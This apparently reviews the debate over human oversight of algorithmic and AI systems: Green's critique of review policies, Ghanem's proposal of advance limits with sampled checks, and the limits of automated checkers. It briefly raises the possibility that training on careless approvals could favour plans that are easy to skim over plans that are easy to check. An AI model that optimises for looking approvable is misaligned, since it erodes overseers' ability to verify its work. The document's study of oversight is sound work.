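All these proposals assume that better review is worth pursuing. Green (2022) questions that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 policy documents and concluded that most research contradicts the policies' premise that people can reliably correct an algorithm. The policies therefore let governments adopt faulty systems by promising a safeguard that doesn't work.

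Green cites a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine a sentence. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

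Human review also lets officials shift blame. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because the chief chose to use the system and the companies chose to supply it.

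Better reviewers wouldn't fully answer this objection. Some systems would be unjust even if they made no mistakes, for example because they expand police surveillance. Effective review could make such a system harder to oppose, because its supporters could point to the errors reviewers had caught.

Green would require agencies, before using a system, to show in a written report that it was appropriate for the decision and that evidence supported the planned human oversight. The public would then review the report, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Some uses would be forbidden. For others, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it was and how much human discretion the decision required.

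Corrêa and colleagues agree that oversight is "not a panacea", but reply that researchers can learn why reviewers fail and improve how reviewers work. Green also thinks some improvement is likely, and says one promising method is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's advice. He doesn't want governments simply to remove human oversight. They disagree mainly about whether an agency may start using a system while it is still finding out if its reviewers can correct it.

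Whether human review is a worthwhile safeguard should depend partly on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would use the system anyway, a reviewer who catches even a third of the errors reduces harm. If the agency adopts the system only because review is promised, the public is exposed to the two-thirds of errors that the reviewer misses. Testing reviewers with planted errors before adoption could provide some of the evidence Green asks for, but it wouldn't settle whether the system should exist.

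### Replacing routine approval

Another objection is that people shouldn't spend time approving routine actions. Under Ghanem's proposal, an accountable person decides in advance which actions a system may take and within what limits. The system carries out those actions without asking, and people check a sample afterwards. Anything outside the limits needs approval, even if it's urgent.

Security software could block a suspicious internet address immediately if the block expires automatically. A person would still approve new code that controls who can log in. People would also decide what the system should do, change its limits and accept any remaining risk. Claude Code's users already reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts.

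Automation has done well on some tasks where software can check the results. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. There may be no comparable automatic test for whether a decision to stop someone's benefits is right.

Mitchell and colleagues also see value in setting limits in advance, partly because careless approvals could affect how AI systems are trained. Developers often train these systems on human feedback, so if tired users approve any plan that sounds confident, training may favor plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are easy to check. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

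Ghanem's evidence is weakest on the central comparison. Ghanem states that checking a sample catches more than approving every action at high volume, but later lists this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The benefits office example shows why it may not always be true. If reviewers spent three minutes on each of 1,200 decisions chosen at random from the 10,000, they would find about 21 errors. If they spent the same total time checking every decision for 21.6 seconds, they would find about 68, but they would also wrongly reverse about 980 sound decisions, compared with 118 in the sample.

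Sampling would find more errors only if reviewers who looked at everything caught less than about 11% of them. Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught slightly more than that overall, but less after 50 or more prompts. A sample can also prevent more harm than the number of errors it finds suggests, if staff trace each error to its cause and correct every decision affected. This works for a wrongly calculated payment but not for a deleted database with no backup.

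Automated checks can also fail on the same cases as the system they are checking. Ghanem describes a 2026 preprint by Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write many versions of the same program. A majority vote among three versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131, but many versions still failed together where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous. Using a different company's model as the checker may not prevent shared failures, since companies often train on overlapping public data. Conventional software tests avoid some of these shared errors, but they can't detect errors in the instructions.

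To offset the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, Ghanem proposes scheduling regular practice without AI and measuring how many planted errors people catch during it. If each of the ten reviewers in the benefits office practiced for half an hour a day, the office would lose 100 reviews a day, 40 more than it can spare.
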